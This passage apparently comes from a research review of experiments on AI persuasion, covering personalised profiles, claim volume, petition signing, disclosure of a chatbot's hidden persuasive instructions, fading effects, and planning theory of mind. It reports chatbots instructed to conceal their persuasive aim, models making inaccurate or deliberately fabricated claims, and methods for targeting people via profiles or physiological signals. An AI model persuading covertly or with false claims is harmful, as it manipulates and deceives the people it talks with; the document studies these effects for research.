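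A one-sentence instruction also increased persuasion more than a profile did. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, while the best prompt told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two other prompts came closer to fitting an argument to a person. One told the model to connect its position with the audience's moral values, and the other told it to draw out the participant's views before arguing. These prompts made the models 0.8 and 1.5 points less persuasive, respectively, than the basic prompt did.

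Part of the explanation may be how much information each prompt produced. In the third study, models made about 22 checkable factual claims per conversation when prompted for facts, 4 with the basic prompt, and 2 with either of the prompts about values and views. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, a profile added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among developer models.

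The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could have made them persuasive. The prompt for facts had a large effect even though only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with it, compared with 78% with other prompts. But the inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

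Hackenburg and colleagues also used an algorithm to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation was predicted to be the most effective. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all conversations. A profile can be part of the combination, but most of the difference must come from the other parts.

### What a missing gain can mean

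Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that their results favour theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages. This is a reasonable reading, but the gain can also be small because messages are poorly matched to people. Suppose a persuader chooses among ten messages that are equally good on average. If their effects on Anna vary by only 0.3 points and the model predicts them perfectly, the formula for the gain from choosing gives 0.46 points. It gives the same gain if the effects vary by 3 points and the predictions have a correlation of 0.1 with them.

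The match may be poor because Anna's profile leaves out her main objection to the flat tax, or because the profile includes the objection but the model can't identify which argument would answer it.

Hackenburg and Margetts considered similar possibilities for their own result. The best case for a policy may have little to do with who is listening, in which case there was little to gain. But GPT-4 may also have had a mistaken picture of what narrow demographic groups believe, so that it misused the facts it had. A comparison of tailored with generic messages can't decide between these explanations. Researchers would have to change the profile and the model's knowledge separately, and then together:

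| The obstacle | Add the relevant fact to the profile | Teach the model what works on whom | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profile lacks the fact | Larger gain | No change | Larger gain |
| The model cannot use the fact | No change | Larger gain | Larger gain |
| Both of these | No change | No change | Larger gain |
| There is little to gain | No change | No change | No change |

Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 more attributes of the person it was trying to persuade, but this made no difference. That is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 only needed a few more attributes of the same kind. However, extra attributes help only if the model can use them, and GPT-4 may have used them badly. A different kind of fact, such as a person's reasons, might also have helped.

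Giving the same profile to different persuaders tests whether they can use it. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 and human debaters received the same six facts. If the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive but not the human debaters, then the facts were useful and the humans could not use them, perhaps because they had only a few minutes. The estimates suggest this but are too imprecise to establish it.

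Giving a model the wrong profile, as in the charity experiments, can show whether its tailoring affects readers at all. If posts written for the right person, the wrong person and a general audience all do equally well, either the model changed nothing important or readers respond alike. If the wrong profile makes a post less persuasive, the model changed something that matters and at least some readers respond differently. Measuring how much tailoring helps still requires a comparison with the generic post.

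Researchers can also test targeting without having a model write the messages. They assign a fixed set of messages at random and estimate which works best for whom, as Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues did with political advertisements. This measures how much targeting can increase persuasion, but only with those messages and the recorded traits.

The reward-model conditions come closest to the last column of the table. The profile included people's own reasons, and the reward model had learned from tens of thousands of conversations after which people reported their opinions. These conditions should therefore have supplied much of the information about people and their reactions that a persuader might otherwise lack, yet the profile still added less than a point. This is the best evidence so far that there was little to gain.

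This evidence is not conclusive, because the reward model could choose only among replies that a single model had written with a single prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this limited the variety of the replies, and that choosing among replies written with different prompts would probably work better. For example, even if a reward model has learned how much loopholes matter to people like Anna, it cannot choose a reply that mentions loopholes if none of the twelve does.

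## What limits persuasion when the profile adds little

In the largest experiment, a profile raised the effect of a conversation only from 8.5 points to about 9. Most of the effect must come from something else, which may also explain why conversations don't move people further. Researchers have looked at several possible factors, some supported by large randomised experiments and others by hardly any evidence.

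### How much the persuader can say

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people change opinions. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was human. In the three experiments about British policy questions, the models were given the prompt for facts and evidence that had worked best in 2025. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the positions to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

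For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching had no clear effect on how persuasive they were (a gain of 1.0 point, −0.5 to 2.5). The researchers also slowed some of the AI's replies to the debaters' speed and shortened them to about the length of the debaters' own.

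| | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Lead over coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | – |
| AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 4.1 pp |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6) |

(The debaters' claims follow from the reported increase of 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, after coaching.)

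Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds the same amount, explained 89% of the variation in how far people moved. The cap cut the AI's claims to about a third and its effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the capped AI should have beaten the coached debaters by more than 3 points, since it made over twice as many claims. They tied, so the debaters had either better claims or some other strength.

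The cap also does not separate the effect of information from that of personalisation. In 55 words, a persuader hardly has room to answer Anna's last objection and add a new argument. Participants rated the capped AI 11.8 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it, and 6.8 points lower on how well they felt understood. The researchers take the larger drop in the first two ratings as a sign that information was what mattered. But an argument that answers someone's own objection probably also seems stronger to them and teaches them more. The cap also added a wait of a minute and a half per reply, which may have made people less attentive or given them time to think of counterarguments.

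More claims could help because each one adds a little, because a long list looks like a strong case, or because a long list is more likely to include the argument that suits the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. If the last is right, making more claims can substitute for having a profile. Suppose there are 60 claims in favor of a flat tax, and only one answers Anna's main objection. A persuader who picks 37 of them at random has a 62% chance of including that one, and a persuader who picks 12 has a 20% chance. A profile that revealed her objection would raise both chances to 100%, a gain of 38 percentage points for the first persuader and 80 for the second.

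Researchers could test this by randomising both the cap and the profile, but these experiments didn't include a profile. If volume can substitute for a profile, that would help explain why profiles added so little in 2025, when the models could write at length. This fits less well with the failure of tailored single messages, although those profiles contained demographic and political facts rather than people's reasons.

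Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) provide a second test of volume in *Just the Facts*. They asked 2,193 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and had a model argue against it. In the first of two experiments, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling the model to be as brief as possible halved its words and cut its claims from 26 to 18, and belief fell by 13.8 points. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the brief version's effect was between 1.5 points smaller and 6.9 points larger than the standard version's. At the rate of 2.6 points per doubling, it would be about 1.5 points smaller, which is at the edge of that range.

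Removing the facts weakened persuasion much more. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. But the model had the participant's own theory and reasons in every version, so the experiment shows that facts matter in a tailored conversation, but not how well they would work without tailoring. There is strong evidence that a persuader needs relevant facts, but weaker evidence that the volume of facts is what limits persuasion, because the best experiment changed several things at once.

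### From agreeing to acting

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether conversations also change what people do. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. A model talked with each participant either about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons or the treatment of pigs, or about something unrelated. Participants could then sign the petition on a separate page with their name and email address, and only those who completed every step counted as having signed.

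In the second of the two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points, but raised support for it by only 0.15 standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points, so the effect on signing was at least 0.39 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on support. So action is not always harder to change than opinion, at least when the action takes only a minute or two.

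A method that changes opinions well may not be the best one for getting people to act. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the effects on support and on signing had a correlation of 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to increase support but raised the signing rate the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points. How much participants said they had learned predicted the effects on support very well (0.87 in the first experiment) but did not predict the effects on signing (−0.15).

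These correlations are imprecise, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. With only 15 and 8 data points, the usual 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8. Each of the eight strategies had about 1,000 participants, so chance alone would spread equally good strategies over 4 or 5 percentage points of signing, and the actual spread was 7.5. The result for the facts prompt is more solid because the researchers planned that comparison before the second experiment. The prompt did raise signing a good deal, but it had no advantage over telling people how to follow through or asking them for small commitments first.

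An exploratory analysis suggests one reason for the difference. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Many supporters presumably had never heard of the petition and only needed to be asked. A campaign collecting signatures would then benefit most from knowing people's baseline opinions, which user models forecast best. A campaign trying to change minds would need to talk to non-supporters instead, and a system that learned from its successes at one task could do badly at the other.

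All of these actions took little time or money. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither study provides much evidence about actions that take more than a few minutes or cost more than a pound.

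### How far people still have to go

The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants whose initial agreement was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. It was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Both figures measure the AI's lead over debaters, not its own effect, and that lead can shrink near the end of the scale even if people there are no harder to persuade. Suppose an AI would move people by 14 points and a debater by 8. For someone who already answers 95 out of 100, both can add at most 5 points, so the AI's lead disappears. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. The difference by knowledge is less open to this objection, and it fits the idea that the AI persuades by telling people things they didn't know. But it is only 1.6 points,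 and people who know an issue well differ from others in many ways.

The researchers also checked twelve other characteristics of the participants, and none clearly changed the AI's lead. Firm opposition isn't much of a barrier either. Among participants who started out against the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI. In the conspiracy experiments, belief fell even among the most convinced. The effect was smaller for theories that people called very important to their view of the world (9.8 points, compared with 14.7), but this difference could be due to chance. However, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence*, a 2025 report on 336 participants, suggests that people with extreme views may become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. This finding comes from reading the conversations, so it is better evidence that some people react this way than that many do.

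### Whether anyone pays attention

Paid experiments can hardly measure this limit, because the payment removes it. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could leave after two turns and still be paid. On average they stayed much longer, which suggests they found the conversations interesting, but they had already agreed to spend time on a survey. The conversations with debaters and their AI rivals lasted 14 minutes, and few people would give a campaign's chatbot that long in their own time.

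A campaign's average effect on its mailing list is the share of people who take part multiplied by the average effect on those who do. If 2% of recipients talk to the chatbot and it moves them by 8.5 points, the average over the list is 0.17 points. If giving the chatbot their profiles adds 0.43 points to the effect on them, the gain measured in 2025, the average rises to 0.18. Getting 3% of recipients to take part, without profiles, raises it to 0.26.

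Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that real differences in exposure are much larger than this. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult. There is therefore a strong case that attention is a major limit, but it rests on how people use media in general, and none of the experiments here measured how many people would talk with a persuasive chatbot without being paid.

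### What people think the persuader wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested trust by changing what people knew about a chatbot without changing the chatbot. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a model about a policy, in a conversation described as campaign outreach. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that aim.

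| What participants saw | Average shift |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 pp |
| AI label | 13.1 pp |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 pp |

The AI label probably made no difference because nearly everyone in all three groups, 98% or more, already knew they were talking to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labels made no difference for written messages either. But learning the chatbot's purpose halved its effect, even though the chatbot had the same prompt and facts. Participants who saw the instructions also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

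They had learned both that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and that it had instructions to hide this, and the second may have bothered them more. In one variation, Costello and colleagues told people only that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.8 points less than in the standard version, but the interval runs from 6.1 points less to 2.5 more, so the warning could have made no difference or removed half of the chatbot's effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which covers two studies with 1,992 and 1,216 participants, reports that brief warnings do offer some protection.

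General trust in AI seems to matter less than knowing what a particular chatbot is for. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the conversations lowered belief by 2.1 points more for each step up a seven-step scale of trust in AI. Belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. Paying participants may also hide part of this limit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could continue, while a voter who saw the same instructions could close the window.

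### Arguments from the other side

In a real campaign, Anna would hear from both sides. None of these experiments compared the effect of one AI persuader with the effect of two arguing opposite positions to the same person, so this point has the least evidence.

The closest findings concern other kinds of support for a person's existing view. Costello and colleagues asked participants how many people close to them agreed with their conspiracy theory. This number did not clearly predict how much their belief changed, and those with the most support still moved by about 7 points. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants had to argue against their own opinion while a chatbot defended it. Hearing their real view defended so well seemed to discourage them from reconsidering it. A persuader might therefore do worse when the reader also hears a good defense of their existing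 view, but neither study tested rival campaigns.

If opposing effects add up, a profile would matter more when two sides compete to persuade the same person. If one side's chatbot moves Anna up by 8.5 points and the other side's moves her down by as much, she ends where she began. If only the first chatbot has her profile, and the profile adds 0.43 points to its effect, she ends 0.43 points higher. The profile then accounts for the whole change, but the change is very small.

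### How much is left after some months

Fading is easier to measure because researchers only have to ask people again. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after their experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and could have been zero. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

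If an effect shrank to 40% of its previous size every month, only 1% would remain after five months. About 14% actually remained, which suggests that most of the change disappears early and a small part lasts, although the 40% and 14% figures come from different experiments. If the gain from a profile faded at the same rate, 0.43 points would shrink to 0.06 after five months.

On other topics, how long the effects last varies more. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot about Republicans' views on the environment, and most of their added warmth towards Republicans was gone within a week. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), AI conversations corrected misconceptions better than a textbook passage at first, but much of that advantage had disappeared after two months. By contrast, Costello and colleagues report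 that in their earlier work the drop in conspiracy beliefs had changed little after two months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifted moral judgements after two weeks, but in only about 50 people. Perhaps changes in policy opinions fade faster than changes in conspiracy beliefs because people keep hearing new reasons to think otherwise about policy, while few ever hear their conspiracy theory discussed again.

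### What a better user model could do about each

A better user model would help most when the message has to be short, such as three sentences. It could also help a persuader avoid some limits by choosing different people. A good forecast of baseline opinions can identify supporters who haven't signed yet, or people who aren't already near the top of the scale. A record of what Anna opens and ignores might show when she is likely to answer. Simple user models can already do some of this targeting and timing, and neither requires knowing which argument would change a person's mind.

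Fading is different, because what Anna hears in the following months can weaken the effect of even a perfectly chosen argument. A persuader might use a user model to detect when her opinion has slipped back, but he would still need to get her attention again. A user model also can't give her a reason to trust a chatbot once she knows it has been instructed to persuade her and hide that it is doing so, and it might make her trust the chatbot even less. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, EU rules on political advertising require advertisers who target people with personal data to tell them the main criteria they used. Those rules do not cover chatbots. If they did, a campaign that used Anna's profile would have to tell her so, and the profile would help only if it gained more persuasion than her reaction to the disclosure lost.

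## Learning what moves a person from their reactions

Whatever a profile contains about Anna, a persuader still has to work out how she would react to an argument. To get a better idea, he could try messages on her, study how other people react, ask her why she holds her view, or watch for signs that an argument has affected her.

### Trial and error on one person

Suppose a fairness message would move Anna by 6 points and a deficit message by 4. The persuader can measure each effect, but every measurement contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If he measures both effects n times, the difference between the two averages has an error of 10 × √(2/n). To detect the difference reliably, he needs this error to be small enough that 2 points is 2.8 times as large. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance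 of noticing a real difference. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/2)² ≈ 392

for each message, or 784 measurements in all. An assistant that tried to persuade Anna twice a day would need about 13 months.

A persuader doesn't need that much certainty, though. He has to send something anyway, so he can send whichever message has worked better so far.

| Measurements per message | Chance of picking the better message | Gain over tossing a coin |
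|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.1 pp |
| 10 | 67% | 0.3 pp |
| 50 | 84% | 0.7 pp |
| 392 | 99.7% | 1.0 pp |

Large differences are also much easier to find. If one message worked 10 points better than the other, 16 measurements of each would be enough.

The bigger problem is that the messages change Anna. If every message permanently moved her by 5 points, she would go from 25 to 100 after fifteen messages, long before the persuader knew which of the two worked better. More realistically, repeated fairness messages would bore her and eventually annoy her. Waiting for an effect to fade doesn't help much, since she may still remember the argument. An experiment with thousands of people avoids this problem because each person needs to see only one message.

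Trial and error is more promising for choosing a kind of message than for choosing an argument. An assistant could learn whether Anna responds better to statistics or to stories by using a different text on a different subject each time. This works only if her preference is much the same across subjects. The assistant would also usually have to judge her reactions from her replies, which are noisier than ratings. If the error were 30 points instead of 10, the assistant would need nine times as many reactions.

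### Using other people's reactions

A persuader who has seen thousands of people react to a message already has a good guess about Anna, which is the average effect. Her own reaction should change this guess, but by how much depends on how strongly people differ. If individual effects have a standard deviation of *s*, measurements have an error of σ, and both follow bell curves, then after n measurements the best estimate for Anna gives her own average a weight of

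s² ÷ (s² + σ²/n)

and gives the rest to everyone else's. Suppose the message moves people by 5 points on average, *s* is 3 and σ is 10. Anna appears to have moved by 15. Her single reaction gets a weight of 8%, so the estimate rises only from 5 to 5.8. If ten independent measurements also averaged 15, her weight would be 47% and the estimate 9.7.

Other people's data become much more useful if a person's reactions to different messages are correlated. Suppose arguments about who gains from a tax move half of all people by 8 points and the other half by only 2. Data from thousands of people could reveal this pattern. The persuader then wouldn't have to measure each message's effect on Anna separately, because her reaction to any argument about who gains, however it is worded, would help him infer which half she belongs to. After four such arguments he would classify her correctly 73% of the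 time, and after sixteen, 88%.

This works only if Anna shares the pattern with the others. She can react differently from the average person, but if other people's reactions to one argument predict their reactions to another, the same relationship has to hold for her. If her reaction to the passage on loopholes depends on something particular to her, such as an uncle who boasts about his tax adviser, no amount of data from strangers will reveal it. As before, the persuader also needs reactions to randomly assigned messages.

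Attempts to learn from many people have had modest results so far. A profile improved the reward models trained on tens of thousands of conversations by less than a point, and a poster's history on ChangeMyView only slightly improved the ranking of replies. In the example with two halves, the persuader could instead have asked Anna what bothers her about the flat tax.

### Answering the reasons people give

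In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general. Pennycook said in Neuroscience News that a debunker normally has to guess what people believe.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why, including any supporting evidence or personal experience. A model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received their explanations and argued against the theory over several turns, while a control group chatted with a model about something unrelated. Across 2,190 believers, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%, or 16 points for someone who started at 80.

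This is a large effect for one short conversation, but tailoring may not explain all of it, because the model differed from an ordinary leaflet in several ways. It had information about which theory the person believed and why, it had a great deal of evidence, and it could reply to objections. Later experiments have tested the effects of some of these differences separately, but not all.

*Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, tested whether a model needs a back-and-forth conversation to lower someone's belief in a theory. In its second experiment, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, the full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a chat about something else lowered it by 1.4. A single message that answered the participant's stated theory and reasons lowered it by 11.8 points. After adjusting for starting beliefs and the control group, the single message had an estimated 79%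 of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%). Most of the information the model needed was therefore probably in what people wrote before it replied.

They also checked that people had come to doubt more than one piece of evidence. The statement that participants rated often included their own evidence. For example, someone might have rated the claim that the moon landing was faked because the flag appears to wave. After reading about the rod that held the flag out, he could lower his rating and still be sure that the landing was faked. In one version, the researchers therefore left participants' evidence out of the statement. Belief fell by 13.3 points, at least as much as in the standard version, so participants had come to doubt the theory itself.

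Prompting the model to argue without evidence made the conversations much less persuasive, as described earlier, even though it still had the participant's reasons. With that prompt, the model made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. So knowing a person's reasons does little to help a persuader who has no evidence that addresses them.

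No group received the opposite treatment, equally good evidence that didn't address their reasons, and Costello and colleagues leave this test to future work. Their analysis of the transcripts can't replace it. Belief fell further when the model's first message scored high on "facts and evidence", but this score combined evidence with rebuttals of the participant's specific claims. Many participants who changed their minds mentioned tailored facts, but people are not always right about what persuaded them.

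*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* comes a little closer. The experiment involved 789 American adults and covered conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, in the days after it happened. Those who talked with a model for five turns ended up with weaker conspiracy beliefs than a control group, some of whom had read a fact sheet about the event (d = 0.38). But unlike the fact sheet, the conversation let people reply. The same sheet also had to address both Democrats who thought the attempt was staged and Republicans who suspected an inside job. The comparison therefore includes the benefit of knowing which theory someone believes, which is much easier to find out than why they believe it.

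A cleaner experiment would give one group of believers rebuttals that a model wrote to answer their own reasons, and another group rebuttals it wrote for people who believe the same theory for different reasons. Both groups would then read the same kind of evidence. Detecting a 3-point benefit from answering people's own reasons would take about 750 people per group. That figure comes from the sample-size formula, assuming that changes in belief have a standard deviation of about 21 points, as the published interval suggests they did in the first experiment of *Just the Facts*.

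### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Asking a person about a belief helps only if the answer is related to why they hold it. The cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus that some beliefs tie people to their family, religion or party, and that information alone is unlikely to have a large and lasting effect on these. If Anna opposes the flat tax because all her friends do, she may still say that it favours the rich, since this sounds like a better reason. Rebutting that argument would not address the main cause of her opposition. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton similarly argues that the longings behind conspiracy beliefs remain after a conversation with a chatbot, and he compares the theories to junk food that leaves people hungry.

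The experiments count against the strongest version of this objection. Rebutting people's stated reasons changed their belief, even when their friends and family shared it, which should hardly happen if those reasons played no part in the belief. But most people kept the belief. Among participants in the second experiment who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the full conversation. The reasons people gave may have supported only part of their belief, or the model may not have convinced them that these reasons were wrong. The experiments also lacked the comparison group needed to rule out that good general evidence against the theory would have worked just as well.

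Asking people for their reasons may also work unusually well for conspiracy theories, because believers differ widely in which evidence impresses them, and most of that evidence is factual and can be checked. Disagreements about a flat tax depend more on people's values. Asking also uses turns that could have been spent presenting facts, which may be why models in the British policy conversations did worse when they drew out people's views first. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting people's reasons before the conversation began.

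### Do models find out before they argue?

In these experiments, researchers asked the questions and gave the model the answers. A persuasive assistant would have to realise by itself that it lacks information and ask for it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a game called MindGames. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of what they believe and want. Planning theory of mind is the ability to use that understanding to change what someone does.

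The persuader has to get a listener to choose one of three policies. He knows how each policy affects three things the listener might care about, and the listener doesn't know four of these nine facts. The persuader may leave things out but must not lie. Suppose the listener is Anna, who is choosing between three tax plans and likes simple tax returns and high revenue. She gives each plan a point for every good effect she knows of and subtracts one for every bad effect.

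| What Anna knows | Flat tax | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Also that the flat tax simplifies returns and that plan C loses revenue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine facts, including that plan B simplifies returns and raises revenue | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A persuader who wants the flat tax has to reveal exactly the right two facts. If he says too little, his listener stays with plan C, and if he tells her everything, she chooses plan B. The right facts depend on what she already knows and what she cares about. The persuader can see both in the "revealed" version of the game, but has to find them out in the "hidden" version.

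The listener was a program that always chose the policy that best fit its values, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and flattery or eloquence had no effect on it. Moore and colleagues compared models with 124 people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test with a newer model. Each figure below comes from about 200 games. Revealing facts at random would win at most 7.5% of games.

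| Persuader | Listener's knowledge and values revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | 65% | 6% |

The older o1-preview did even better than o3 when it could see the listener's knowledge and values (78%), but it also did worse than people, by 11 percentage points, when it couldn't. Many of the people never won, but they tended to ask questions first. They asked about everything the listener knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In their first message, people revealed an average of 0.5 facts, compared with 2.3 for o1-preview. People also won more often as the conversation went on, whereas the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

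The models chose facts well once they knew the listener's preferences, so their weakness was in learning those preferences and waiting until they had. Moore and colleagues tried changing the instructions for the hidden version, running 20 games for each change. A hint that the listener's preferences might be worth asking about made o1-preview ask more but not win more. An example of a successful game raised its success rate to 60%. When the researchers replaced free conversation with an explicit choice on each turn between asking and revealing, o1-preview won 80% of games. The model was already able to use the answers, and a developer could probably get it to do so with fairly simple software around it.

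### People are easier to persuade than the program

A persuader that doesn't ask questions may still do well with real listeners, because people volunteer information and respond to more than facts. In the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues had people play the program's role, using assigned values. In the hidden version, o3 now won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. o3 asked less than one question every two games, and the facts it revealed would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

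Judged by their assigned values, the listeners never chose a worse policy than the program would have chosen with the same information, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so they were not simply making mistakes. When two policies looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while a person might go along with what the persuader wanted.

In a final experiment, listeners used their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. o3 won 43% of games without the survey answers and 94% with them. If the difference is real, it is by far the largest benefit of a profile in any of these studies. But the two figures come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included games they had planned to exclude.

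The researchers had excluded the 224 of 370 completed games (61%) in which the listener's first choice was not the policy that best fitted their survey answers. Much of this mismatch must be confusion about the game, since half of the listeners' first choices were also wrong when the researchers had told them what to value. Still, a profile would be least useful for the listeners whom the survey described badly, and the 94% figure leaves them out.

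All of these games used models from 2025 or earlier. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on a related skill, making simulated characters believe certain things by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, a character who is outside when a coffee machine is moved out of the kitchen will still believe it is there. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people. This shows that models have become better at planning what others will believe, but the characters had no hidden opinions, so the models had nothing to ask them. These studies did not test whether the models of late 2026 would ask Anna about her reasons before arguing.

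A system can also try to infer what it hasn't asked. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuader that uses what the listener has written to infer what she intends to do, then uses that intention to infer what she wants, and uses both to infer what she believes, before choosing a strategy. If Anna writes that she would need to see the figures, it might infer that she intends to keep resisting, wants to avoid being fooled and believes that the numbers don't add up. Each inference depends on the one before, so an early mistake affects all the later ones, and asking her would be a useful check.

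### Reading heart rate and pupils

People's bodies also react to arguments. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes, in which the model argued against an opinion they had chosen from a list. In two of the conversations, the model received a summary of the measurements after each reply and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned only halfway through that the model could use these signals.

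Before participants knew whether the model had the signals, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it did (0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, their opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position when it had the signals (0.06 to 1.07). On a scale from 0 to 100, this would be about 9.5 points, compared with less than half a point from a written profile in the largest experiment. But with only 24 people, the interval runs from 1 to 18 points.

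It is also unclear whether the signals caused the difference, because the model got either both the measurements and the instructions to adapt, or neither. In an earlier test, human judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in almost all replies written with both, in 15% of those written with the instructions alone, and in 3% of those written with the measurements alone, which suggests that the model needed both. But a model told to adapt to a fast pulse will do so whether or not the pulse is real. To show that reading the person matters, Wei and colleagues would have needed to give the model somebody else's measurements in some conversations.

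Participants may have found the model more persuasive with the signals simply because it asked fewer rhetorical questions and made more statements, which a persuader could do with everyone. On average, 68% of its replies in the transcripts contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it did not.

Even genuine signals would be hard to use. They could give a persuader many more measurements than ratings do, since Anna's pupils react to every message. But they show only that something affected her, not what it was or which way it moved her. Her heart might beat faster because the passage on loopholes has won her over or because it has made her angry. Wei and colleagues treat the signals as ambiguous and don't claim that the model recognised emotions correctly.

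### Knowing someone's reasons and knowing their traits

A persuader who knows only that Anna is 28, liberal and a graduate has to choose a message based on how other young liberal graduates react. This requires that someone has studied their reactions and that Anna is typical of them. If she tells him she opposes a flat tax because the rich would gain from it, he knows what his argument has to address without inferring it from data about similar people. He may still lack a good answer, though, and she may have left out what matters most to her.

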